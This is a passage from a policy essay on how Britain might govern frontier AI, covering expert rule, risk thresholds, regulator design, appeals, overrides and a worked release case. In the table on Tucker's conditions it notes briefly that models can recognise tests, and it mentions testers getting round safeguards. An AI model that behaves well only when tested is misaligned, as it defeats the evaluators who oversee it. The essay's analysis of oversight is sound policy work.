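Jason Brennan takes that last point much further. In *Against Democracy* (2016), he argues that people have a right not to have high-stakes decisions imposed on them by incompetent or careless decision-makers. We would not accept a murder verdict from jurors who had slept through the trial, and he thinks most voters are about as uninformed as those jurors. He defends epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable. One version keeps elections but adds a council of people who have passed a demanding test. The council could veto laws but not make them, which makes it the purest expert check that any of these philosophers proposes.

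Brennan's answer to Estlund is that the ignorant have no right to impose their mistakes, not that experts have earned the right to rule. But his complaint is mainly about voters, and it is weaker against MPs who can summon witnesses and read a report from AISI. Somebody would also have to write the competence test. On AI, the people best placed to write and pass it would come largely from the industry, which makes capture a bigger danger than it would be on a general council. AISI's accident in July 2026 also showed that experts' competence cannot be taken for granted.

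Philip Pettit's defence of unelected bodies is more modest and easier to accept. In *Depoliticizing Democracy* (2004) he argues that the public can have more control over government when elected politicians do not make certain decisions. For example, politicians have a personal stake in where their constituency boundaries fall, so most voters would rather have an independent commission draw them. For Pettit, the people control government partly as authors, by choosing who writes the laws, and partly as editors, by challenging decisions afterwards.

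Pettit's argument fits some AI decisions very well. When the White House picks which organisations get a powerful model first, it has a party interest in the result, so it would be safer to leave the choice to an official with no election to win. Deciding whether artists deserve payment is different, because the politicians' stake there is mostly an ordinary interest in winning votes from people who care about the answer. Pettit's condition that people can challenge decisions is also demanding. If a regulator approves a model on the basis of secret tests, the public has very little it can challenge.

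Tucker observes that voters can sack a failed government and keep their faith in the system, but they cannot sack unelected officials, so repeated failures may turn them against the system itself. Voigt, in *Non-Majoritarian Institutions*, reports that some political scientists already blame such bodies for strengthening populists. The 2025 polling on AI shows no sign of a revolt against experts. In it, 89% of British respondents wanted an independent regulator, though none of them had yet experienced the mistakes one might make.

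### A threshold that facts alone cannot set

Dahl's remark about risk can be stated exactly. Suppose officials must decide whether to delay a new model. If the model is harmless, delay causes a loss of C, for instance through lost business and late medical discoveries. If it is harmful, releasing it causes a loss of L. Call the probability that it is harmful p, and assume for now that a delay would prevent all the harm.

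If a model has probability p of being harmful, releasing it has an expected loss of p × L, where L is the loss from releasing a harmful model. Delaying it has an expected loss of (1 − p) × C, where C is the loss from delaying a harmless one. Officials should therefore delay when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × C, which is the same as p being greater than C/(C + L).

Suppose AISI's researchers estimate a 3% probability of harm, and two ministers accept the estimate. One minister thinks a harmful release would be 100 times as bad as a wrongful delay, and the other thinks it would be 10 times as bad.

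| | L is 100 times C | L is 10 times C |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold, C/(C + L) | 1/101, or about 1% | 1/11, or about 9% |
| Expected cost of release at 3% | 3 × C | 0.3 × C |
| Expected cost of delay at 3% | 0.97 × C | 0.97 × C |
| Decision | Delay | Release |

The ministers agree about the science but reach opposite decisions. At 3%, the choice depends on whether L is more than about 32 times C, and no experiment can determine how many late cancer treatments are as bad as one attack on a hospital.

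Better science still helps, because the ministers' values affect the decision only when the researchers' estimate is between about 1% and 9%. At 0.5% both ministers would release the model, and at 12% both would delay it. Experts could also correct the assumption that a delay prevents all the harm. If a rival is about to release an equally dangerous model, a delay might prevent only half the harm, and the thresholds would roughly double, to about 2% and 17%.

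The formula is least useful for the worst outcomes. Someone who counts human extinction as almost infinitely bad will get a threshold close to zero, and no model will ever pass. Someone else will reply that millions of people could also die during a delay if AI would have cured their diseases. They disagree about C and L, and people who test models for a living have no special authority on either.

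Leaving p to experts and C and L to politicians is harder than it looks. The philosopher Heather Douglas shows why in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), which discusses a study of rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic chemical. Pathologists read the same liver slides on three occasions between 1978 and 1990 and reached different counts of cancers. Many slides were borderline. Calling them cancerous risked overregulating a safe chemical, and calling them benign risked missing a dangerous one. A pathologist's judgement about which mistake was worse could therefore affect the data before anyone calculated a probability.

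When a model produces a recipe for a toxin with one step missing, AISI's testers must decide whether to count the attempt as a success. If they do, they may delay a harmless model, and if they don't, they may pass a dangerous one. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey argued that scientists can avoid such choices by reporting probabilities and leaving others to act on them. But any probability the testers report depends on how they graded the borderline recipes.

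Douglas argues that values may influence how much evidence a scientist demands but must never replace evidence. A tester may count incomplete recipes as successes because missing a danger would be terrible, as long as she says so. Her belief that AI companies need restraining would not justify reporting a success that did not happen. The sensible response for government is to publish the grading rules where that is safe and let elected politicians argue about them.

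Some of the main bodies involved already roughly follow this division. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025), written by around a hundred experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, summarised the evidence on risks without recommending policies. MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee also want ministers to decide how much risk is acceptable. But the government has still not published any thresholds, so in practice the developers choose C and L for everybody.

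### Tucker's conditions for delegating power

Tucker turned many of these arguments into a checklist in his book *Unelected Power* (2018), and Money and Banking reprints the checklist. It applies only to agencies that politicians cannot direct from day to day, and it requires a wide public debate before anyone creates one. A field must also meet all seven of his conditions. The table applies these conditions to AI policy as a whole and to one narrow task, keeping models that would help a beginner make a biological weapon off the market.

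| Tucker's condition | AI policy as a whole | Keeping biological-weapons help off the market |
|---|---|---|
| Legislators can specify the goal | No. Growth, safety, jobs and artists' rights conflict | Probably, with a published standard |
| Public preferences are stable and concern a major social cost | Partly. People want regulation but disagree about its purpose | Yes. Almost nobody wants such models on sale |
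| Politicians have trouble committing to the policy | Sometimes | Yes, especially when a favoured company's model fails |
| The tools should work, and outside experts can judge them | Too varied to say | Partly. Tests find real flaws, but models can recognise tests |
| Officials make no big choices about values, distribution or political power | No | Yes, if legislators set the threshold |
| Legislators can oversee the agency | Barely | With difficulty, since most results are secret |
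| Professional esteem binds officials to the goal | Partly | Partly. Companies can offer them far more money |

AI policy as a whole clearly lacks a purpose the public has agreed on. Tucker thinks much the same of environmental policy, and he contrasts it with financial stability, which nearly everyone supports. Preventing AI-made pathogens has similarly broad support, but deciding how fast AI should replace office workers looks more like environmental policy, with perhaps even less agreement.

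The narrow task comes closer to meeting Tucker's conditions but still falls short, most obviously on the condition about tools. A central bank knows roughly what will happen if it raises interest rates, while AISI cannot be sure that a model which behaves well in a test will behave well afterwards. The task is also weak on oversight by legislators, which a government could improve sooner by letting a few MPs and their technical advisers see the evidence. Making Britain wait until it has fixed both weaknesses, as a strict reader of Tucker would, seems too strict because it leaves the decision with the companies, which meet fewer of the conditions than any public agency would.

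Once a field qualifies for an agency, Tucker wants it run by a committee whose members each have one vote and serve long, overlapping terms, with no single politician controlling appointments. AISI has one director, whom the government appoints. Tucker also thinks an agency should take on several jobs only if they belong together and each meets the seven conditions. Neither CAISI nor the European Commission would qualify, because CAISI tests American models while helping to protect their makers from foreign rules, and the Commission enforces the AI Act while promoting European technology.

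His last set of rules deals with emergencies. An agency that wants to use its legal powers in a way nobody foresaw should consult elected politicians first, and only they may extend its powers. Money and Banking says that threats to the Federal Reserve's legitimacy grew sharply with its emergency lending in the financial crisis and the unconventional tools it used afterwards. AI regulators will probably need such a rule sooner, since by the summer of 2026 agents from several companies and from AISI itself had already done things that no statute was written to address.

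## Designing oversight of advanced AI: which decisions go to which body

Overseeing advanced AI involves at least seven separate decisions, and a body that is good at one of them may be a poor choice for another.

1. Setting the risk threshold above which a model must wait
2. Measuring a model against that threshold
3. Securing access to the model and the developer's records
4. Ordering a delay or a halt
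5. Hearing the developer's appeal
6. Overriding the usual process in an emergency
7. Renewing the powers or ending them

In Britain in December 2026, developers take most of these decisions by default. Each company sets its own threshold, chooses who may see a model early and picks the release date. AISI does some of the measuring when developers let it. The last three decisions, on appeals, overrides and renewal, don't arise because no British body has the power to halt frontier models.

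### What MPs proposed in November 2026

On 18 November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published a list of ten gaps it had found in the British framework, with recommendations for closing each. Most of the gaps match one of the seven decisions.

| Gap | Decision it affects |
|---|---|
| No definition of acceptable harm, and no risk thresholds | Threshold |
| No statutory power to get access to models | Access |
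| No independent verification of developers' safety claims | Measurement |
| Weak controls on training, containment and companies' internal use of models | Access and halting |
| No safety evidence required before release | Measurement |
| No mandatory incident reporting | Access |
| No power to restrict or halt deployment | Halting |
| Weak safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse | Halting |
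| Poor rules on liability and redress | Mostly a matter for the courts |
| Weak protection for whistleblowers | Access |

The list of ten gaps has no entry for appeals, overrides or an expiry date, so a bill drafted from it alone would lack the parts of a law that restrain a regulator.

The committee leaves the decision on acceptable risk to ministers, who answer to Parliament, and does not treat AISI as a regulator. These positions suggest a separate regulator that could halt a model, with AISI supplying the evidence.

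MPs thought a regulator would not be enough and suggested that Britain may also need a general legal duty on developers to prevent harm, a set of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention. A general duty goes out of date more slowly than a rule about a named technology, but a developer may learn what the duty requires only when a court enforces it, probably after the harm has occurred.

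Opinion in the Commons has changed considerably since May 2024, when the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence* endorsed leaving AI to the regulators of each sector.

Other designs divide the work differently. Alex Sobel, who chairs the Joint Committee on Human Rights, wants a single AI regulator that would both set and enforce policy, according to UK Parliament. That would let an unelected body decide what risk is acceptable, a decision the business committee reserves for ministers. The campaign group ControlAI would make AISI the regulator, under a department that the prime minister has since abolished. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* describes a slower route to a regulator, with ministers holding interim powers until a later bill creates one. Interim powers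 would arrive sooner, but the minister holding them might also be trying to attract the companies' investment.

The government has not replied to the business committee; the usual two-month deadline would fall in mid-January 2027. Ministers' position has shifted over the year. In January a minister told the Lords that close collaboration with the companies was "the best way to proceed", according to Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026). In April, when an MP asked about requiring independent safety assessments before companies develop AI with dangerous offensive capabilities, Narayan repeated the policy of regulating most AI where people use it, according to UK Parliament. By October, in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), Narayan was promising to "legislate wherever necessary", although Breese found the government still struggling to agree how far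 rules should go.

The four principles that Andy Burnham announced on 30 November come closest to an answer. Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, says he told Burnham that they echoed its report. But the principles include no power to halt a model, so a developer could fail an independent check and release the model anyway.

### Cost, speed and jurisdiction

A new regulator would cost little by the industry's standards. If it needed the £66 million a year that AISI had before its move, and six frontier developers split the bill equally, each would pay £11 million. Staffing it would be harder, because it would compete with AISI for the same few researchers, and both would lose some to the companies.

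A more serious objection is that regulators can be too slow. America's nuclear regulator took about three and a half years, from 2017 to 2020, to review NuScale's small reactor design. If the length of the cyber tasks that AI models can complete kept doubling every five months, it would grow more than 300-fold during a review that long. A regulator of frontier AI would have to work in weeks, using evidence the developer gathered during training.

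In the June 2026 debate on an AI regulation bill, one speaker objected to waiting for the science to settle, saying that waiting had produced only "partial, piecemeal and voluntary action", according to Westminster Brief. The speaker's example was job applicants whom software rejects without their knowledge. This is a good argument for acting on harms people already suffer. It is weaker for frontier models, where a rule written too early may measure the wrong thing, though a law can create powers now and leave the figures until later.

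Jurisdiction is the hardest of the three. A British order could keep a model off the British market, but it could not stop a company in California from building the model, or a criminal abroad from using it. It would have almost no effect on an open model already online. Companies still want to sell in Britain, which gives its regulators some leverage. In April 2023 the Competition and Markets Authority blocked Microsoft's purchase of the games company Activision Blizzard, although both firms were American. The authority cleared the deal that October, after Microsoft gave up some cloud-streaming rights. Frontier AI is a harder case because the developer's own government may want the opposite outcome, as AISI found when it lost early access to new models.

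### Setting the threshold and measuring against it

Four kinds of body could set the threshold. Developers know their models best, but they profit from a loose threshold. A regulator could update it quickly, but would be deciding how much danger other people should accept. Parliament could write it into an Act, which would give it the most authority but make it the hardest to change. Ministers could set it in regulations made under an Act, with both Houses voting on each version.

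Some campaigners want Parliament to set the limit itself, at zero. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* would prohibit the development, deployment and operation of superintelligent systems. In September more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to back a ban proposed by Sobel, and the government said a ban was not the right approach, according to Stan's *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026). A ban avoids arguments over percentages, but someone still has to judge whether a partly trained model is on course to become superintelligent.

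Regulations that both Houses approve seem the best compromise. Ministers could revise them in a few months, and would have to defend each figure in public. The regulations could set two figures instead of one. The regulator would have to allow release below the lower figure and refuse it above the upper one. A minister would decide the cases in between, in public and by a deadline, and release would be refused if she did nothing. A politician would then make the decisions that depend most on values, but those decisions would also attract the most lobbying.

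Measurement should stay with scientists, and there is a decent case for separating them from the body that orders a halt. A tester who must defend a halt in court may start to grade borderline results with the court in mind. AISI's staff also learn a lot from informal conversations with developers, who would say less to someone who could shut them down. But a regulator without its own experts could not check AISI's findings. To avoid the same problem, Congress gave the US nuclear regulator its own research office when it created the agency. A British regulator would need at least a small team able to rerun AISI's tests.

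Private evaluators could add capacity, as long as the regulator chose them and the developer's only role was to pay them. No evaluator could promise certainty, and AISI has told the prime minister that current safety methods have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times.

Experts will disagree about borderline models, so the law should say how to settle those disagreements. A single director would have to hide the disagreement or be unable to decide. One alternative is the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee, whose nine members each have a vote on interest rates. The Bank publishes how each member voted. If a regulator's board did the same, the public could see that a decision had passed by five to four and judge it accordingly.

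### Securing access

Voluntary access for testers costs nothing and keeps relations friendly, but it fails whenever a developer or its government changes its mind. A statutory right of access would let a regulator fine companies that refused, though foreign firms might never pay. A simpler rule might work better against those firms: no company could sell a model in Britain until the testers had seen it. Refusing access would then keep a model off the British market, just as failing the test would.

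That rule would miss models that developers use only internally, and internal use caused much of the trouble with AI agents in the summer of 2026. A British law could cover internal use at companies with laboratories in Britain, such as Google DeepMind. For other companies, Britain would depend on American law or on an agreement to share test results with CAISI.

In his October speech, Narayan cited the factory inspectorate of 1833 as a precedent. Parliament created it because earlier laws against child labour had achieved little without anyone to enforce them. Its four inspectors covered thousands of mills and could enter them without the owners' permission. Narayan concluded that laws need expert institutions. Britain has the opposite problem with frontier AI, where AISI has more than a hundred technical experts but no law to enforce.

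Burnham made a similar suggestion to MPs, that independent experts be "potentially embedded within the AI labs". The American nuclear regulator already does this at power plants, stationing at least two resident inspectors at each one and moving them on after seven years at most so that they do not become too friendly with the operator. An inspector inside an AI company could see how staff use a model months before its release. The company would want guarantees about trade secrets, and would probably try to hire the best inspectors.

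### Halting a model, hearing the appeal and overriding both

The power to halt a model needs a deadline, and a rule about what happens if the regulator misses it. An American drug company may begin a clinical trial 30 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration puts the trial on hold. A similar rule for AI would stop officials from delaying a model by doing nothing, but it would also reward developers for submitting more paperwork than officials could review in time. If a missed deadline meant refusal, developers would have a reason to cooperate, but the regulator would have no reason to hurry. It might be sensible for a missed deadline to mean approval for a small update, and refusal for a model much more capable than any already on sale.

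On appeal, a court could check only whether the regulator followed the law, or a tribunal could decide the whole case again. A full rehearing protects companies better against a bad technical judgement, but it gives the decision to judges with less expertise. Appeals can be quick when the law demands it. The tribunal that hears competition cases scheduled Microsoft's appeal over its takeover of Activision for July 2023, three months after the decision. More importantly, the model should stay off the market during the appeal, because otherwise a developer could make any halt pointless by appealing.

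A minister could override the regulator by stopping a model sooner than it would, or by allowing a release against its advice. Stopping a model should be easy, because a mistaken stop loses the developer a few weeks of business, while nobody can recall an open model once it is released. Even a stop needs conditions, as shown by the American order against Anthropic in June 2026, which came without detailed reasons or an end date. British law could require the minister to give reasons within 48 hours, and the order could lapse after 14 days unless the regulator confirmed it.

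The Bank of England Act 1998 offers a precedent for the riskier kind of override. The Bank sets interest rates without government instructions, but in extreme economic circumstances the Treasury can give it an order. The order lapses after 28 days unless both Houses approve it, and after three months in any case. No government has used the power. For AI, the vote would have to come before a model's release, since the model could be copied around the world within 28 days.

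The Bank is also an example of how to make an expert body explain its failures. The chancellor sets the inflation target, and if inflation moves more than one percentage point above or below it, the governor must write the chancellor an open letter explaining what happened, what the Bank is doing about it and how long the governor expects the problem to last. The chancellor replies in public.

Mervyn King wrote the first such letter in April 2007, when inflation had reached 3.1% against a target of 2%, and went on to write more than a dozen. Mark Carney had to explain inflation that was too low, and Andrew Bailey wrote a series in 2021 and 2022, as inflation rose to a peak of 11.1%. The letters did not bring inflation down, and no governor lost the job over one, but they put each governor's reasons and forecasts on the record, where MPs and economists could later compare them with what happened.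 After its forecasts went badly wrong, the Bank asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, to review them and published his criticisms.

The most useful feature of these letters is that a number triggers them. AISI's letter of 29 November had no such trigger, and Burnham decided whether to publish it. A statute could require AISI's directors to write publicly whenever a developer released a model above the threshold or denied them a new model for more than 14 days. That rule would have required them to report the loss of access to Claude Mythos 5.1 by 23 September, the day before Politico revealed the White House's request. It might also have annoyed Washington, which matters when access depends on goodwill. A minister who overrode a halt should also have to write a letter, naming the estimate she was setting aside.

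### Promotion, purges and expiry dates

Until the mid-1970s, the US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted civilian nuclear power and licensed the plants. Critics, including some scientists in its own laboratories, said it was putting promotion ahead of safety. Congress split the agency in 1974. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over safety in January 1975, and a separate agency took over research and development.

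The split did not change attitudes at once, partly because the same regulatory staff moved to the new agency. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. President Carter's commission of inquiry, under the mathematician John Kemeny, found that the old promotional outlook still influenced the regulators. Oversight became much stricter afterwards, but it could still fail. In late 2001 NRC staff wanted to shut the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio by the end of the year to check for cracks. The owner asked for more time, and the NRC agreed to wait until February. Workers then found that acid had eaten a hole the size of a football almost through the reactor's lid. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the owner's finances had heavily influenced the decision to wait.

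No American commercial reactor has melted down since 1979. Utilities ordered hardly any new ones for three decades after that, though high costs and weak demand explain much of the drop. Congress decided the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had become too cautious, and in 2024 told it to rewrite its mission so that licensing would not needlessly limit nuclear power. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed one of its commissioners.

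Separating safety oversight from promotion of the industry is worth doing, but it achieves less than its supporters hope. The NRC had a clear duty to safety, yet it let the industry's finances influence it in 2001. The case for a split in AI is still strong, because Narayan is a minister both in the department that promotes the industry and in the one that houses AISI. A new British regulator would recruit heavily from AISI and AI companies, and its first leaders would matter as much as its statute.

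No statute can fully protect a regulator from a government determined to purge it, because a Commons majority can change the statute. A statute can still make a purge slower and more visible by giving board members overlapping terms and requiring published reasons for any dismissal. It can also require the regulator to lodge its test results with a parliamentary committee or a foreign institute, so that the findings survive even if new leaders cancel the decisions based on them.

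Powers over a technology that changes this fast should also expire unless Parliament renews them. A three-year limit, for example, would force ministers to ask whether the threshold still measured the right thing. Renewal votes can be a formality, as when MPs renewed the emergency powers in the Coronavirus Act 2020 every time ministers asked. An independent review due six months before the vote would help. A hostile government could also abolish a regulator by letting its powers lapse without a vote. To guard against this, the powers could continue for a further year if Parliament had not voted either way.

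### One model under three designs

Suppose an American company wants to release a new model in Britain. AISI's researchers estimate a 3% chance that within a year criminals will use it to cause serious harm, such as shutting down a group of hospitals. The company estimates 0.3% and says AISI switched off filters that real criminals would face.

The minister wants the model released partly because the company has promised investment and partly because defenders need strong models too. Woollacott (2026) reports in *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that two pilot schemes have used frontier AI to help find and fix more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in government systems. If attackers will soon have similar models, a delay could leave hospitals worse off.

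| | Institute with voluntary access | Separate statutory regulator | EU model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the threshold | The company | Ministers, with both Houses' approval | The company, under a general duty to control systemic risks |
| Who measures | AISI, if invited | AISI, with a legal right to the model | The company first; the Commission if it decides to |
| Who decides on release | The company | The regulator's board | The company; the Commission can intervene |
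| By when | Whenever the company likes | 30 days after it submits the model | No deadline before release |
| What the minister can do | Ask | Override in public, with a vote first | A national minister can only lobby the Commission |

Under the voluntary design, which is roughly how Britain works now, the company gives AISI two weeks with the model. The researchers report their 3% and how they got round the safeguards. The company fixes some of the weaknesses, which might bring the risk down to 2%, and releases the model on the date it had planned. The researchers can warn the minister, but she wants the release and has no power to stop it. Nobody has to explain why 2% was acceptable. If AISI made the disagreement public, the company might not invite AISI next time.

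A separate regulator would have to settle the disagreement. Suppose the threshold is 1%, between AISI's estimate of 3% and the company's 0.3%. The ordinary average of the two is 1.65%, which means a halt. When estimates differ by a factor of ten, risk analysts often prefer the geometric mean, the square root of the two numbers multiplied together. That is about 0.95%, which means release. Since the choice of average can change the decision, the rule for combining estimates has to be set before anyone knows whom it favours. Better still, the regulator could start from AISI's figure and make the company show why it is too high, since the company has most of the evidence.

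The company would have until day 21 to show that the filters stop nearly all the attacks. If it succeeded, the board should allow the release. Otherwise, the board would vote by day 30 to delay release for 60 days while the company improved the safeguards, and the model would stay off the market during any appeal. The minister could overrule the board only by publishing her reasons and winning a vote in both Houses.

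This design could fail in three ways. A government with a large majority might win that vote easily. The company might skip Britain altogether, and British hospitals would face attackers who had the model while the hospitals did not. And during the three-month wait, the tasks that rival models could finish would grow by about half at a five-month doubling rate, and a less careful company might release something just as dangerous.

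Under the EU approach, the company decides first whether to release the model, and it does not need the Commission's permission. AISI's 3% figure would have no formal standing in the EU. The scientific panel could alert the Commission if it learned of the danger, but officials would probably not use their powers until the model was on sale.

The EU's approach also fails on who is in charge, because the Commission has its own industrial and trade interests to weigh. National ministers cannot overrule the Commission on an AI model of this kind, which does protect the decision from one government's investment plans. The EU's great advantage is its size. A company that might abandon 70 million British customers to avoid a delay would be much more reluctant to abandon 450 million Europeans.

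On balance, the separate regulator handles this case best, because it is the only one of the three designs in which someone other than the company must decide before release. It would also be the easiest for a foreign company to walk away from. An agreement with the EU or the United States to recognise each other's tests would reduce that risk and probably be worth some loss of control over the threshold.

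### What a second chamber could add

The House of Lords would be most useful while Parliament was still writing the law. Its committee on delegated powers examines clauses that let ministers make rules later. An AI bill would need many of them, because the threshold, the test methods and the list of covered models would all change too often to put in an Act. Peers could press for a vote in both Houses on every change to the threshold, and for an expiry date. If ministers added new powers after the committee had reported, as they did with the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in October 2026, peers could also ask for a second look.

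The Lords would then have greater formal power over the threshold than over the Act itself, because the Parliament Acts do not apply to regulations. If the Act required both Houses to approve the regulations, peers could block a reckless threshold permanently. But neither House can normally amend regulations, so peers would have to accept a flawed figure or reject it and leave the old one in force.

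Peers would rarely dare to use their veto over regulations. In October 2015 they voted to delay regulations that cut tax credits, which top up the incomes of low-paid workers. The chancellor dropped the cuts a month later, but the government also commissioned a review that recommended taking away the veto. Ministers decided not to act on the recommendation, but the threat has probably encouraged peers to be careful since.

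Peers could not do the work required in the 30 days after a company submits a model, because they have no laboratory and no power to make a Californian company hand anything over. They also have no better claim than AISI's scientists to decide that a 1% risk is acceptable and a 3% risk is not. An override vote would be the most awkward case, because ministers would say that elected MPs had already accepted the risk, and most peers would feel obliged to agree.
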